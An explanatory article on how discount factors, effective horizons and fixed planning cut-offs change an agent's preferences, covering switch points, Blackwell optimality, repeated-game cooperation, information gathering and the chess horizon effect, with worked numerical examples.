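# How planning horizon and discount rate change what an agent prefers

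## What are a planning horizon and a discount rate?

A planning horizon is how far into the future outcomes can be and still affect a present choice. A discount rate measures how quickly an outcome counts for less the later it comes. Economists use both to describe how people save, borrow and spend, and engineers use them to build controllers and learning programs. Both fields call whatever makes the choice an agent, whether it is a person, a firm or a program.

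Suppose an agent can have a reward of 10 now or a reward of 15 in five steps, with nothing else at stake. If it gives every step equal weight, it waits for the 15. If it takes 5% off a reward's weight for each step of delay, the 15 is worth about 11.61 to it now, and it still waits. At 10% per step, the 15 is worth about 8.86, so it takes the 10. The rewards are the same in each case, but the agent's preference changes at a rate somewhere between 5% and 10%.

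### Rewards, policies and returns

The standard mathematical model of choice over many steps is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state, which includes everything about the present that affects what can happen next. The agent picks an action, receives a reward (a single number, possibly zero or negative) and moves to a new state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. In the opening choice, the two policies to compare are taking the 10 and waiting through five rewards of zero for the 15.

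The return of a policy is the sum of the rewards it collects, weighted by when they arrive. The weights come from the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, counting from now. Taking the 10 gives a return of 10, and waiting gives 15γ⁵. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent compares expected returns, which are averages over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

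A return is calculated for a whole policy, so it includes every reward the policy brings. If the agent could take the 10 and still collect another 10 four steps later, the comparison would be between 10 + 10γ⁴ and 15γ⁵, and waiting would have the lower return at every value of γ. Because the return is a sum, policies with different patterns of reward can also have the same return. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) point out in *Time Discounting and Time Preference* that the economists' version of the formula ranks a flat sequence and a roller-coaster sequence equally if their discounted sums are equal, though a person might well care about the difference.

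An agent with γ = 0 is myopic, since it chooses by the immediate reward only. As γ approaches 1, later rewards count almost as much as present ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to keep γ below 1, which is that the return then stays finite even if a task never ends, provided rewards have an upper limit. Without discounting, a reward of 1 at every step and a reward of 2 at every step both add up to infinity, so the agent can't use the sum to choose between them.

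### Converting between the rate and the factor

Economists usually state impatience as a rate r, like an interest rate, which corresponds to a discount factor of γ = 1/(1 + r). A discount rate of 5% per step gives γ = 1/1.05, or about 0.952. At 5% compound interest, 10 grows to only 12.76 in five steps, so receiving 15 in five steps is better than receiving 10 now. Equivalently, the 15 is worth 11.75 today.

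A discount factor γ corresponds to a discount rate r = 1/γ − 1, so γ = 0.9 gives a rate of about 11.1%, slightly more than the 10% one might expect. The rate falls as the factor rises, so a patient agent has a high factor and a low rate. Some reinforcement learning textbooks call γ itself the discount rate, which causes some confusion.

The meaning of both numbers also depends on how long a step lasts. A discount rate of 5% per step is low if a step is a year but very high if it is a second.

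### The effective horizon

Strictly speaking, an agent with a given γ looks ahead forever, because γᵗ gets very small but never reaches zero. Interpreting γ as a chance of survival gives a more useful measure of how far ahead the agent looks.

Suppose an agent does not discount, but the process it is in has a probability of 1 − γ of ending after each step, regardless of the state or the agent's action. The process reaches step t with probability γᵗ, and the agent collects the reward rₜ only if it does, so that reward adds γᵗrₜ to the expected total. Summing over all steps gives the discounted return. The agent therefore ranks policies the same way as one that discounts by γ per step in a process that never ends.

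Under the survival reading, the agent is certain to get step 0, gets step 1 with probability γ, step 2 with probability γ², and so on, so the expected number of steps is S = 1 + γ + γ² + …. Multiplying by γ removes the leading 1, so γS = S − 1, which gives S = 1/(1 − γ). This number is called the effective horizon. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) even classes discounting as a finite-horizon setting that people often mistake for an infinite one, since steps far beyond 1/(1 − γ) contribute very little.

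*Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) considers an industrial process with hourly steps and a 70% chance of lasting 20 years, or 175,200 steps. Solving γ¹⁷⁵²⁰⁰ = 0.7 gives a γ of about 0.999998 and an effective horizon of about 491,000 hours, or 56 years. This would be the average life of such a plant if its chance of failing each hour stayed constant. Real plants wear out, so geometric discounting is a coarse model of a lifetime, as the paper notes.

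With γ = 0.9 the effective horizon is 10 steps, but the agent still gives weight to later rewards. If it receives the same reward at every step, the steps after the tenth contribute 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the total discounted reward. As γ gets closer to 1, the share beyond the effective horizon approaches roughly 37%.

Other definitions put the horizon at a different point. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* defines the effective horizon as the number of steps that account for half of the total discount weight, and calls 1/(1 − γ) the "quasi-horizon". At γ = 0.95 these are about 13.5 and 20 steps, which is why the paper remarks that such an agent plans no further than about 10 to 20 steps ahead. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon as the number of steps needed to cover all but a chosen fraction ε of the total weight. The table applies these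 definitions to a constant stream of rewards.

| Discount factor γ | Discount rate per step | Effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) | Weight beyond it | Steps covering half the weight | Steps covering 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 2 | 25% | 1 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 11.1% | 10 | 35% | 7 | 29 |
| 0.95 | 5.3% | 20 | 36% | 14 | 59 |
| 0.99 | 1.0% | 100 | 37% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 37% | 693 | 2,995 |

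All of these figures assume steady rewards. A large enough reward can affect an agent's choice even when it lies well beyond any of these horizons. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1,000 that arrives in 50 steps, five effective horizons away, is worth about 5.15 now, so an agent would choose it over an immediate reward of 5.

### Discounting, planning depth and deadlines

An agent that takes the 10 in the opening choice may have any of three quite different reasons, and people often run them together.

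The agent may discount steeply. With γ = 0.8, it counts the 15 but values it at only 4.92. Or it may have a short planning depth, which is the number of steps it simulates before it chooses. An agent that simulates only three steps leaves the 15 out of its calculation, even if it does not discount at all. Or the task may have a deadline. If it ends after step four, the 15 never arrives, so even an agent that does not discount and has unlimited planning depth should take the 10.

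The three agents make the same choice here, but different changes would make them wait. If the delayed reward rises from 15 to 50, the steep discounter waits, because 50 × 0.8⁵ is about 16.4, which is more than 10. The shallow planner still takes the 10 (unless it estimates the value of the state where its simulation stops), and so does the agent with the deadline. The shallow planner waits if it can simulate six steps, and the agent with the deadline waits if its deadline moves to step ten.

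The difference also affects what we can conclude about the agent's preferences. A shallow planner may care a good deal about step five but not have computed it, so more computation would change its choice. More computation would not help the steep discounter choose differently, because it has already counted the later reward, which is too small after discounting to change its choice.

A deadline is part of the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes tasks that last a fixed number of steps from episodic tasks, which end when the agent reaches a terminal state, such as checkmate or the exit of a maze. Other tasks never end. For these, the designer either discounts future rewards or has the agent maximize its average reward per step, which needs no discount factor.

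The distinctions between these concepts are less sharp in the mathematics than in the world. If the discount factor is read as the chance of surviving each step, discounting amounts to a deadline at an unknown date. An agent may also stop caring about rewards after a fixed step, however far ahead it can compute. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* covers both geometric discounting and a fixed cut-off with one definition, in which a discount function is any list of non-negative weights with a finite sum. Geometric weights keep shrinking but never reach zero, while the weights of an agent with a cut-off are zero after some step m. The term "planning horizon" loosely covers both.

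In economics, Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence, including the risk that it never comes or that one's tastes will have changed. They use "time preference" only for preferring immediate utility to delayed utility as such, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the person. An observed γ of 0.9 could come from time preference, from other reasons for discounting, or from both.

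### Where the ideas came from

Economists wrote about the motives behind patience long before they had a formula for it. John Rae's 1834 list included the wish to leave something to one's heirs, the capacity for self-restraint, the uncertainty of life and the pull of immediate pleasures. According to Frederick and colleagues, Paul Samuelson's 1937 article *A Note on Measurement of Utility* compressed all these motives into a single number, the discount rate.

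Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, shows that Samuelson was trying to measure how much utility a person gets from income when he assumed a constant discount rate. He planned to observe how someone spreads a sum of money over time at a known interest rate, and infer the utility from their spending. This required a rule for comparing utility at different dates, and he chose a constant rate for simplicity.

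Samuelson did not claim that his model showed what is good for people or how they really behave. He wrote that "any connection between utility as discussed here and any welfare concept is disavowed", and he called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a discounted sum. Economists adopted the model anyway, both to describe behaviour and to judge public policy. Frederick and colleagues attribute its success largely to its simplicity and its similarity to the compound-interest formula, not to empirical research.

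Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, gave the model a more formal footing. He proved that simple postulates about how an agent ranks consumption programmes that run for ever imply impatience for at least some broad classes of programme. One of the postulates was stationarity, which Fievet illustrates with money. Someone who is indifferent between 1,000 euros today and 1,100 euros in a year should also be indifferent between 1,000 euros in five years and 1,100 euros in six. Discounting with a constant γ satisfies stationarity, but hyperbolic discounting, where the rate starts high and then declines, does not. Manzini and Mariotti (2007), in *Choice Over Time*, see little justification for stationarity, either as a description of people or as a standard for them.

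They also draw attention to a result by Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein that complicates any talk of "the" discount factor. When the options are single rewards at single dates, one can represent the same preferences with any γ between 0 and 1, provided one adjusts the utility function to match. For instance, an agent with γ = 0.9 that values a reward at its face amount ranks all such options exactly as an agent with γ = 0.81 that values a reward at its square. In the opening choice the first agent compares 10 with 8.86, the second compares 100 with 78.5, and both take the 10. So γ measures patience only once something else has fixed the scale of the rewards. In reinforcement learning the designer does this by writing the reward numbers down. With people, an experimenter has to assume or measure it. (For streams of rewards the freedom mostly disappears, because squaring each reward does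 not preserve the order of sums.)

Richard Bellman, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, developed the method for finding the best policy. Bellman (1953), in *An Introduction to the Theory of Dynamic Programming*, studied processes made of many operations in a row, where the outcomes of earlier operations can guide later ones. Listing every possible sequence of choices soon becomes impractical, since two actions a step over 20 steps already make more than a million sequences. Bellman instead looked for a policy, which gives the best action for each state. He relied on the fact that whatever the first move of an optimal policy is, the rest of the policy must be optimal from the state that move leads to. The value of a state is then the highest total an available action can give, counting the next reward plus γ times the value of the next state.

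This lets the agent work backwards. At γ = 0.9, the 15 is worth 13.5 one step before it arrives, then 12.15, 10.94, 9.84 and, five steps before, 8.86, which the agent compares with the 10. If a task has no last step to work back from, the program starts with guesses and repeatedly applies the same rule to every state. Each round shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. Reducing the error to below 1% of its initial size takes at most 44 rounds at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99, so a designer may choose a low γ to speed up the computation, regardless of how much later rewards matter.

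## At what degree of patience does the preferred option change?

An agent choosing between 10 now and 15 in five steps prefers to wait when 15γ⁵ is greater than 10, where γ is the discount factor. This happens when γ is above (2/3)^(1/5), or about 0.922, which corresponds to a discount rate of about 8.4% per step. At exactly that value, both options are worth 10 and the agent has no preference. A switch point is a value of the discount factor at which the top-ranked option changes.

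An agent prefers a larger reward B in d steps to a reward A now if its discount factor γ is above (A/B)^(1/d). For 10 now or 15 in five steps, this switch point is about 0.922. Raising the later reward to 50 lowers it to 0.725, while keeping the later reward at 15 and extending the delay to 50 steps raises it to 0.992. Even a short wait can require a lot of patience if there is little to gain. If the later reward is 10.01, the agent waits five steps for it only if γ is above 0.9998, an effective horizon of about 5,000 steps.

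With one early reward and one larger, later reward, there is a single switch point, and every agent above it waits.

### Why more patience can reverse a choice twice

When options contain several rewards, more patience does not always favour the same option. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) show this in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* with a task they call the hazard fork. The left branch gives a reward of 10 immediately. The right branch gives nothing at first, then 50, then −50, so its return is 50γ − 50γ². They contrast this with a trap-jackpot fork, where the left branch again gives 10 immediately and the right branch gives 200 after four steps, for a return of 200γ⁴.

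| γ | Hazard fork: return of right branch | Agent's choice | Trap-jackpot fork: return of right branch | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8.00 | left | 0.32 | left |
| 0.4 | 12.00 | right | 5.12 | left |
| 0.5 | 12.50 | right | 12.50 | right |
| 0.7 | 10.50 | right | 48.02 | right |
| 0.8 | 8.00 | left | 81.92 | right |
| 0.9 | 4.50 | left | 131.22 | right |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | left | 200.00 | right |

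In the hazard fork, the right branch wins only when γ is between about 0.276 and 0.724, the two solutions of 50γ − 50γ² = 10. A very impatient agent gives little weight to anything after the first step, so it takes the 10. At γ = 0.5, the gain of 50 is discounted to 25 and the loss that follows it to 12.5, so the right branch is worth 12.5 and the agent prefers it to the 10. A very patient agent weighs the loss almost as heavily as the gain, so the two nearly cancel and it takes the 10. Agents with γ = 0.2 and γ = 0.9 therefore make the same choice, and an observer could not tell from that choice alone which agent is more patient.

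The trap-jackpot fork has no late penalty and only one switch point, at (10/200)^(1/4), or about 0.473. Samiei and colleagues round this to 0.5 in their text. They use the two forks to motivate a learning method that combines several discount factors.

### Counting the switch points

One can compare two reward streams by subtracting one from the other at each step. In the hazard fork, subtracting the left branch's rewards from the right branch's gives −10, 50 and −50, so the difference in return is −10 + 50γ − 50γ². The right branch is better where this difference is positive, and the agent's preference can change only where it equals zero.

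Descartes's rule of signs limits how many such points there can be. The number of positive solutions equals the number of sign changes between consecutive nonzero coefficients, or is smaller by an even number. The hazard fork has two sign changes, so it has either two solutions or none. (If the gain and loss were 30 instead of 50, the right branch would never be worth more than 7.5, and there would be no solutions.) The trap-jackpot fork has the coefficients −10 and 200, with one sign change, so it has exactly one solution.

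The rule also counts solutions above 1, which no discount factor can reach. The running total of the differences gives a stricter test, because there can't be more switch points between 0 and 1 than sign changes in this total. In the hazard fork, the running total is −10, 40, −10. If the final penalty were 30 instead of 50, it would be −10, 40, 10, with only one sign change, and the agent would prefer the right branch at every γ above about 0.232. With the penalty of 50, the agent switches back at high patience only because the penalty is large enough to make the right branch worse in total.

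Investors call this the problem of multiple internal rates of return. An investment's internal rate of return is the discount rate at which its discounted payments add up to zero. Suppose a mine costs 10 to open, earns 50 a year later and costs 50 to clean up the year after that. These amounts are the differences from the hazard fork. The mine has two internal rates of return, about 38% and 262%, and is worth opening only at discount rates between them. A common rule of thumb is to accept an investment if its internal rate of return is higher than the cost of capital. At a cost of capital of 10%, both of the mine's rates pass this test, but opening it loses about 5.87 in present value.

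A choice between two options can have any number of switch points. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) prove in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* that, for any even number of chosen discount factors between 0 and 1, there is a decision problem with only two policies in which the better policy changes at exactly those values. One policy collects a reward of 1 immediately. The other collects a series of rewards whose discounted return crosses 1 at each chosen discount factor. For example, successive rewards of about 0.90, 1.04, −3.65, 5.21 and −2.60 produce switches at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

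In that example, the choice makes very little difference, because the two returns differ by less than half a percent for any γ between 0.2 and 0.8. An agent near a switch point is always close to indifferent by its own standard, but the choice may still matter a great deal by another. In the hazard fork, agents with γ just below and just above 0.724 both value their chosen branch at about 10, but the more patient agent collects 10 in total while the other collects nothing.

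### Problems with many states

The agent chooses only once in the forks, but in a Markov decision process it may have to choose at every step, forever. The number of switch points is still finite if there are finitely many states and actions. Grand-Clément and Petrik explain the reasoning, which goes back to a 1962 proof by the statistician David Blackwell.

Under a fixed policy, the value of each state equals its expected reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Solving these linear equations, one per state, gives each value as a ratio of polynomials in γ, so the difference in value between two policies is also a ratio of polynomials. Two policies can therefore tie at only finitely many values of γ, unless they tie at every γ. There are also only finitely many policies to compare, since it is enough to consider those that always take the same action in the same state.

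An income of 1 at every step forever, starting now, is worth 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. An agent therefore prefers it to a single payment of 10 now when γ is above 0.9.

The range of γ splits into finitely many intervals, each with a policy that is optimal throughout it. According to Grand-Clément and Petrik, an algorithm dating back to Smallwood's work in 1966 can find all of these intervals, but nobody has shown how long it might take.

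The argument assumes an agent that maximises its expected return. Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, explain why it fails for an agent that also cares about risk. Discounting shrinks the rewards at stake in later steps, which makes the agent effectively less averse to risk. The agent may then prefer a cautious action in a state early on and a riskier action in the same state later. Its policy therefore has to depend on the time step as well as the state, which leaves infinitely many policies to compare.

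### Blackwell optimality

If there are finitely many intervals, one of them must extend up to 1. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every γ close enough to 1. The Blackwell optimal policy takes the 10 in the hazard fork and goes for the 200 in the trap-jackpot fork.

Every Blackwell-optimal policy also maximises the average reward per step over an infinite future, but a policy that maximises this average may not be Blackwell optimal. Gains and losses over a finite time don't affect this average, so it is zero for both branches of both forks and can't distinguish between them.

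Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the lowest value above which every optimal policy is also Blackwell optimal. It is 0.724 in the hazard fork, 0.473 in the trap-jackpot fork and 0.922 in the choice between 10 and 15.

It may seem enough to find the point from which a Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal, and Grand-Clément and Petrik note that earlier papers often treated the two as the same. They give an example with three actions to show the difference:

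- Action 1 pays 1 at once.
- Action 2 has a return of 6γ − 8γ², which is above 1 only when γ is between 1/4 and 1/2.
- Action 3 has a return of (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ², which reaches 1 at γ = 3/4 and is lower everywhere else.

Action 1 is optimal at every γ from 1/2 upwards, and it is the only Blackwell-optimal action. But actions 1 and 3 tie at γ = 3/4, so a program that solves the problem there might return action 3. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore 3/4.

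A designer who knew this threshold could find a Blackwell-optimal policy by setting γ above it and using any standard method, but the threshold is hard to determine. Grand-Clément and Petrik derive a safe value for γ from the number of states, the size of the rewards and the denominators of the probabilities. This value is much closer to 1 than necessary. When the choice between 10 and 15 is written as a process with seven states, their formula gives a γ within about 10⁻⁹⁵ of 1, although any γ above 0.922 would work.

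In *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) obtain tighter guarantees by comparing only policies that differ in a single state. But better proofs can't remove the difficulty entirely, because some problems have thresholds very close to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues cite earlier constructions with random transitions in which the effective horizon at the threshold grows roughly as 2^(n/3), where n is the number of states, so it doubles with every three states added. A longer effective horizon also requires more computation, so in the worst case a designer may not have enough computing power to use a γ that is certain to be high enough.

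Setting γ to exactly 1 can leave an agent indifferent between a quick success and a slow one, even when the task is sure to end. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) consider language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The model receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Without discounting, a short correct response and a long one are equally good. If the reward shrinks slightly with every token (a word or part of a word) of reasoning, the short one earns more.

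Too much discounting favors speed over accuracy. One example compares a quick policy that is right with probability 0.9 to a careful policy that is always right but is equally likely to take one or two extra steps. The preferred policy changes at a discount factor (γ) of about 0.932, below which the quick policy has the higher return.

Ayoub and colleagues prove that, if the set of policies is finite, a Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest accuracy and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest successful responses on average. They also report that discounting substantially shortened responses to maths problems while accuracy matched that of undiscounted training. Each question has its own Blackwell discount factor, so a single γ is sure to preserve accuracy only if it is above the highest of them.

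### Decision problems in which the switching never stops

An agent often does not know the exact probabilities in its environment. In a robust Markov decision process, it knows only that they lie within some set, and it judges each policy by the worst case in that set. *Beyond discounted returns* (Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille, 2023) gives an example with two actions in which the better action keeps changing however close γ gets to 1, so no policy is Blackwell optimal.

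As γ rises, the worst-case probabilities for each action move along the edge of that action's set. Grand-Clément and colleagues shape the two sets so that their edges meet infinitely often as γ approaches 1, and the better action changes each time the two worst cases coincide. Infinitely many changes are impossible in an ordinary process, because the probabilities are fixed. They are also impossible if each action's set has flat sides, because the worst case then stays at one corner once γ is high enough.

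The example is contrived, and the authors show that its practical importance is limited. A Blackwell-optimal policy exists for virtually all the kinds of set that people use, as long as the worst case for each action is independent of the others. Even in the example, one policy's return per step comes as close as one likes to the best possible, provided γ is high enough. The agent keeps switching between actions as γ rises, but the actions differ less and less.

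The problem is more serious when the worst cases for different actions are linked, because the best policy may then never stop changing as γ approaches 1. Grand-Clément and colleagues discuss the Big Match, a classic game in which an agent decides in each round whether to continue or to stop for good, and an adversary can make stopping worse only by making continuing better. At any given γ, the best policy is to stop with a small fixed probability in each round. That probability falls continuously towards zero as γ approaches 1.

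These policies also do badly on average reward. In the worst case, each earns an average of 0, whereas an agent that tosses a coin once to decide whether to stop immediately or continue forever is guaranteed an average of one half. In this game, making the agent more patient never leads it to the policy with the best long-run average.

### Cooperation in repeated games

Switch points also determine when two self-interested players can sustain cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects. Suppose each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. Defecting earns a player more whatever the other does, so in a single round both defect.

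Now suppose the game repeats with no known last round, and both players follow a strategy called grim trigger. Each cooperates until the other defects, and from then on defects for ever. A player who keeps cooperating has a return of 3/(1 − γ). A player who defects now gets 5, followed by 1 in every later round, for a return of 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good when

3 ≥ 5(1 − γ) + γ, which means γ ≥ 0.5.

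Cooperating yields 2 less than defecting in the first round and 2 more in every later round. This difference changes sign once, so the preferred option changes at only one value of the discount factor γ. If γ is the chance that the game continues to another round, the players can sustain cooperation when that chance is at least 1/2.

The threshold depends on the payoffs and on how quickly the other player reacts. If a lone defector earned 9 instead of 5, the threshold would rise to 0.75. If five rounds passed before the punishment started, the defector would gain 2 in each of them, and cooperation would require γ⁵ ≥ 0.5, or a γ of at least 0.871.

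Above the threshold, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed. A player who expects the other to defect in every round does best to defect too, no matter how patient they both are.

### How patience affects information gathering

Gathering information usually reduces reward now and increases it later, so the discount factor can change how much an agent learns before it acts. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026) compares two agents that search equally far ahead. One maximises only reward. The other minimises expected free energy, a quantity from a theory of perception and action called active inference. In these tasks, that amounts to maximising reward plus the information the agent expects to gain.

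In the diagnosis task, the agent must identify which of four conditions is present. It can run either of two tests as often as it likes. Each run subtracts 1 from its reward and gives the right result 80% of the time. A correct diagnosis adds 10 and a wrong one subtracts 50. In the bandit task, one of four options gives a reward of 10 and the others give 1. Before choosing, the agent can inspect an option, which subtracts 0.5 and is also 80% accurate. The table gives the share of 500 attempts in which each agent found the right answer.

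| γ | Diagnosis: values information | Diagnosis: reward only | Bandit: values information | Bandit: reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 86.4% | 88.0% | 59.2% | 64.0% |
| 0.95 | 89.2% | 88.2% | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| 0.99 | 97.2% | 90.2% | 85.6% | 63.6% |
| 1.00 | 97.4% | 89.6% | 86.2% | 70.0% |

At γ = 0.95 the agents perform about equally well. The gaps of one to three percentage points could easily be chance with 500 attempts. At 0.99 the agent that values information leads by 7 points on diagnosis and 22 on the bandit. It succeeds more often because it gathers more evidence. Its average number of tests per diagnosis rises from 6.1 to 9.9, while the reward-only agent stays at about 6.

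The gain in reward is smaller than the gain in accuracy because the extra tests cost money. On diagnosis at γ = 0.99, the agent that values information averages a reward of −1.56, and the other agent averages −1.65. On the bandit, they average 6.23 and 5.53.

Cooper and Velasquez say the preference changes because heavier discounting cuts the effective horizon below the number of observations the agent needs. This is doubtful, because the effective horizon at γ = 0.95 is 20 steps, twice as many as the agent uses for a diagnosis at γ = 0.99. A simpler explanation is that discounting reduces the value of a reward with every step of delay. At γ = 0.95, delaying a reward of 10 by one step reduces its value by 0.5. A yes-or-no test with 80% accuracy provides at most about 0.19 nats of information (a nat is a unit like the bit, but based on natural logarithms), and the agent counts each nat as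 one unit of reward, so the information is worth less than the delay takes away. At γ = 0.99 the loss is only 0.1, so the information can be worth the delay. This rough calculation puts the switch point near γ = 0.98, between the two values that Cooper and Velasquez tried.

Patience made no clear difference in a third task, the Tiger problem, where the agent listens at two doors to work out which one hides a tiger. Both agents succeeded at least 99% of the time at every γ. The penalty is 100 for opening the wrong door and only 1 for listening, so even the agent that optimizes only for reward has good reason to keep listening.

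## What happens when an agent ignores everything beyond a fixed number of steps?

A cut-off removes everything beyond a certain step from the agent's calculation, while discounting only gives later rewards less weight. Designers use cut-offs mainly to save computation, because the number of possible action sequences grows quickly with each added step.

### How a depth-limited search works

An agent with a planning depth of d chooses as follows:

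1. It simulates the sequences of d actions it could take from its present state.
2. It gives each state where a sequence stops a leaf estimate, which is a number standing in for everything that could happen afterwards.
3. It carries the values back towards the present with Bellman's rule, assuming the best available action in each state.
4. It takes the first action of the best sequence.

The score of a sequence is therefore

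r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵈ⁻¹r_(d−1) + γᵈV̂(s_d),

where V̂(s_d) is the leaf estimate for the state reached after d steps. Most agents of this kind then plan again from the new state, over a window of the same length. Engineers call this a receding horizon, since the end of the window moves forward with the agent.

*On the Implications of Lookahead Search in Game Playing* (Mirrokni, Thain and Vetta, 2018) traces lookahead search to Claude Shannon's 1950 proposal for a chess-playing computer. In a game, the searching player must also simulate the other players' moves, and assumes that each of them picks the move that scores best for that player.

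If an agent has exact value estimates for the states where its lookahead stops, one step of lookahead is enough. Suppose it can have 10 now or 15 in five steps, with γ = 0.95. Waiting one step puts it in a state worth 15 × 0.95⁴, or about 12.22. The agent discounts that by 0.95 to get 11.61, which is more than 10, so it waits. Simulating every step up to the reward would give the same figure.

Search depth matters only to the extent that the agent's estimates of value beyond the last step are wrong or missing. Suppose the agent searches d steps ahead, and its estimate for every state it reaches there is within ε of the true value. It multiplies these estimates by γᵈ, where γ is the discount factor, so its score for each first action is off by at most γᵈε. It may overrate the action it picks by that much and underrate the best action by the same amount, so the chosen action can be worse than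 the best one by up to 2γᵈε. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 5, this maximum loss is 9 at a depth of one step, 1.2 at 20 steps and 0.05 at 50. This assumes that the agent simulates the steps correctly, and a deeper search with a faulty model can do worse than a shallower one. Without discounting, the maximum loss does not shrink with depth, and a deeper search helps only if the states it reaches are easier to judge.

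In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024) steer a simulated vehicle using a learned estimate of the reward beyond the last step a planner searches. When the vehicle's learned policy proposes a move that might lead to a crash, the planner takes over and searches a few steps ahead for a safe route. In one example, it can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and both routes earn about the same reward within those few steps. A puddle lies further along on the right, beyond the planner's range, but the planner still goes left because the learned estimate at the end of the right-hand route is lower. Banerjee and colleagues also prove that the reward lost in these recoveries falls exponentially as the planner looks further ahead.

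### Telling a cut-off from a steep discount rate

Increasing the later reward shows the difference between a cut-off and discounting. An agent that simulates three steps, and doesn't estimate the value of anything after them, will take 10 now over a million in five steps because it never considers the million. An agent that discounts will wait if the later reward exceeds 10/γ⁵, which is about 17 at γ = 0.9 and 320 at γ = 0.5.

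The test is harder to apply in practice. At γ = 0.1, the later reward has to exceed a million before the agent will choose it, so an experimenter who stopped at 1,000 would mistake a very impatient agent for one with a cut-off. Testing people is harder still, because a second million may mean much less to them than the first. If there is a limit to how much any sum of money can matter to someone, a person who discounts but has no cut-off may still turn down every offer.

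Moving a reward closer is often more practical than enlarging it. If an agent simulates three steps, including the current one, and doesn't discount, a reward two steps away has full weight and one three steps away has none. For an agent with γ = 0.9 and no cutoff, each extra step of delay reduces the reward's weight by 10%.

Both tests assume the planning depth is fixed. *Complexity and Bounded Rationality in Individual Decision Problems* (Diasakos, 2009) models a person who decides how far to think ahead by weighing the benefit of further search against its cost. In this model, a large enough finite benefit will always make the person search further. A big enough prize can therefore change the choice of someone with a short planning depth, just as it changes the choice of someone who discounts.

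Diasakos also uses such choices to estimate the cost of thinking. In one example, a person takes a branch worth 5 when searching three steps deeper would have revealed a plan worth 11.25. Diasakos interprets the difference of 6.25 as the cost of the extra search. This assumes that the person could have searched further and decided not to, but someone who could not see that far would make the same choice.

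### Putting off work for ever

A cut-off can also make an agent postpone something it could do at any time. Suppose an agent can idle or work at each step. Idling gives a reward of 0.05. Working gives nothing immediately and 10 on the next step, and then the task ends. The agent plans over a window of five steps, with no discounting or leaf estimate.

Working now scores 10. Idling three times and then working scores 10.15, because the 10 still arrives on the last step of the window, so the agent idles. At the next step, the window has moved forward by one and the same plan scores 10.15 again, so the agent keeps idling and never works.

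At γ = 0.99, idling forever is worth 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5, while working immediately is worth 9.9. Even without discounting, the agent would have to idle for 200 steps to collect the reward of 10 that it could have earned on the second step by working.

The length of the window matters in an odd way:

| Window | Best plan without discounting | What the agent does | Best plan at γ = 0.99 | What the agent does |
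|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | idle (0.05) | never works | idle (0.05) | never works |
| 2 steps | work now (10) | works at once | work now (9.90) | works at once |
| 3 steps | idle once, then work (10.05) | never works | work now (9.90) | works at once |
| 5 steps | idle three times, then work (10.15) | never works | work now (9.90) | works at once |

Without discounting, the agent prefers one first action when it plans one step ahead, a different one at two steps, and the original again at three. The preferred action can therefore switch more than once as planning depth increases, just as it can when the discount factor changes. The agent with a two-step window works only because the window is too short for it to postpone the work.

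Each plan is sensible for the window it covers. If the window had a fixed end, the agent would idle for three steps, work on the fourth and collect 10.15. Because the window moves, the agent replans before it reaches the step where it planned to work, so the moving window is a kind of time-inconsistent preference.

A leaf estimate alone would not stop the agent from idling. Suppose the agent valued every unfinished state at 10 because it could always work later. Idling would then add 0.05 without reducing the 10, so the agent would keep idling. Discounting inside the window gives it a reason to prefer the 10 sooner. At γ = 0.99, idling three times and then working scores about 9.75, less than the 9.9 for working now.

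Even mild discounting can make the agent work at once. Putting off the work by one step lowers the discounted value of the reward by 10γ(1 − γ), which is 0.099 at γ = 0.99, about twice what the agent earns by idling for that step. The agent works at once for any γ between about 0.005 and 0.995, provided the window is at least two steps long. Above 0.995 it idles forever, which is correct by its own standard because, with so little discounting, receiving 0.05 at every step forever is worth more than the 10.

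### The horizon effect in game programs

Early chess programs searched a few half-moves ahead (a half-move is one player's turn) and then scored the position, mostly by counting pieces. When a program could not save a piece, it would often make a pointless sacrifice to delay the loss until just past the end of its search. Berliner (1973) called this the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* and traced it to the combination of a fixed scoring rule and the rule for when to stop searching.

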